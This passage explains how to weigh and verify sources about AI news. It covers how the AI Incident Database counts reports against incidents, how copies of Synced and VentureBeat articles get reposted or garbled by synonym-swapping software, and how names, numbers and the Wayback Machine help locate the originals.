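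The database's editors keep reports and incidents separate for this reason. According to *Cataloging AI Gone Wrong*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the database held 1,174 articles about 77 incidents in its early days, or about 15 per incident. The number of reports roughly shows how much attention an incident received. To judge how well established the incident is, a reader has to count the reports with first-hand information.

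### Copies on other sites

Some copies of Synced articles are harmless. Prathyush SP's *The Staggering Cost of Training SOTA AI Models* (2019) reposts part of the opening of Synced's cost article, published 12 days earlier, and refers readers to the source for the rest. The excerpt ends before the cost figures, so it could not support a claim about them.

Reworded copies are a bigger risk. Synced's article on AI21 Labs has 50 comments, all automatic link notices. Of these, 41 carry the title of one newsletter from the technology site VentureBeat, or a variation on it. The original title begins "AI model training costs on the rise". In one copy it became "AI mannequin practising charges on the upward thrust", evidently because software replaced words with supposed synonyms.

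Those are copies of VentureBeat's article, but the same can happen to Synced's articles. Software that swaps synonyms may also change the words inside quotation marks, and a rewriter can add a quotation that was not in the original. Any quotation found in a copy therefore needs checking against the original, and one that is missing there should not be used without another source.

Searching for names and numbers is a good way to find the original, because rewording usually leaves them unchanged. A search for "XLNet" and "61,440" will work better than one for a phrase from the copy. Synced's own articles are at syncedreview.com, with the publication date in the address. If the page has disappeared, the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine may have saved it. In a paper summary, the paper's title is often in the last line before the credits.
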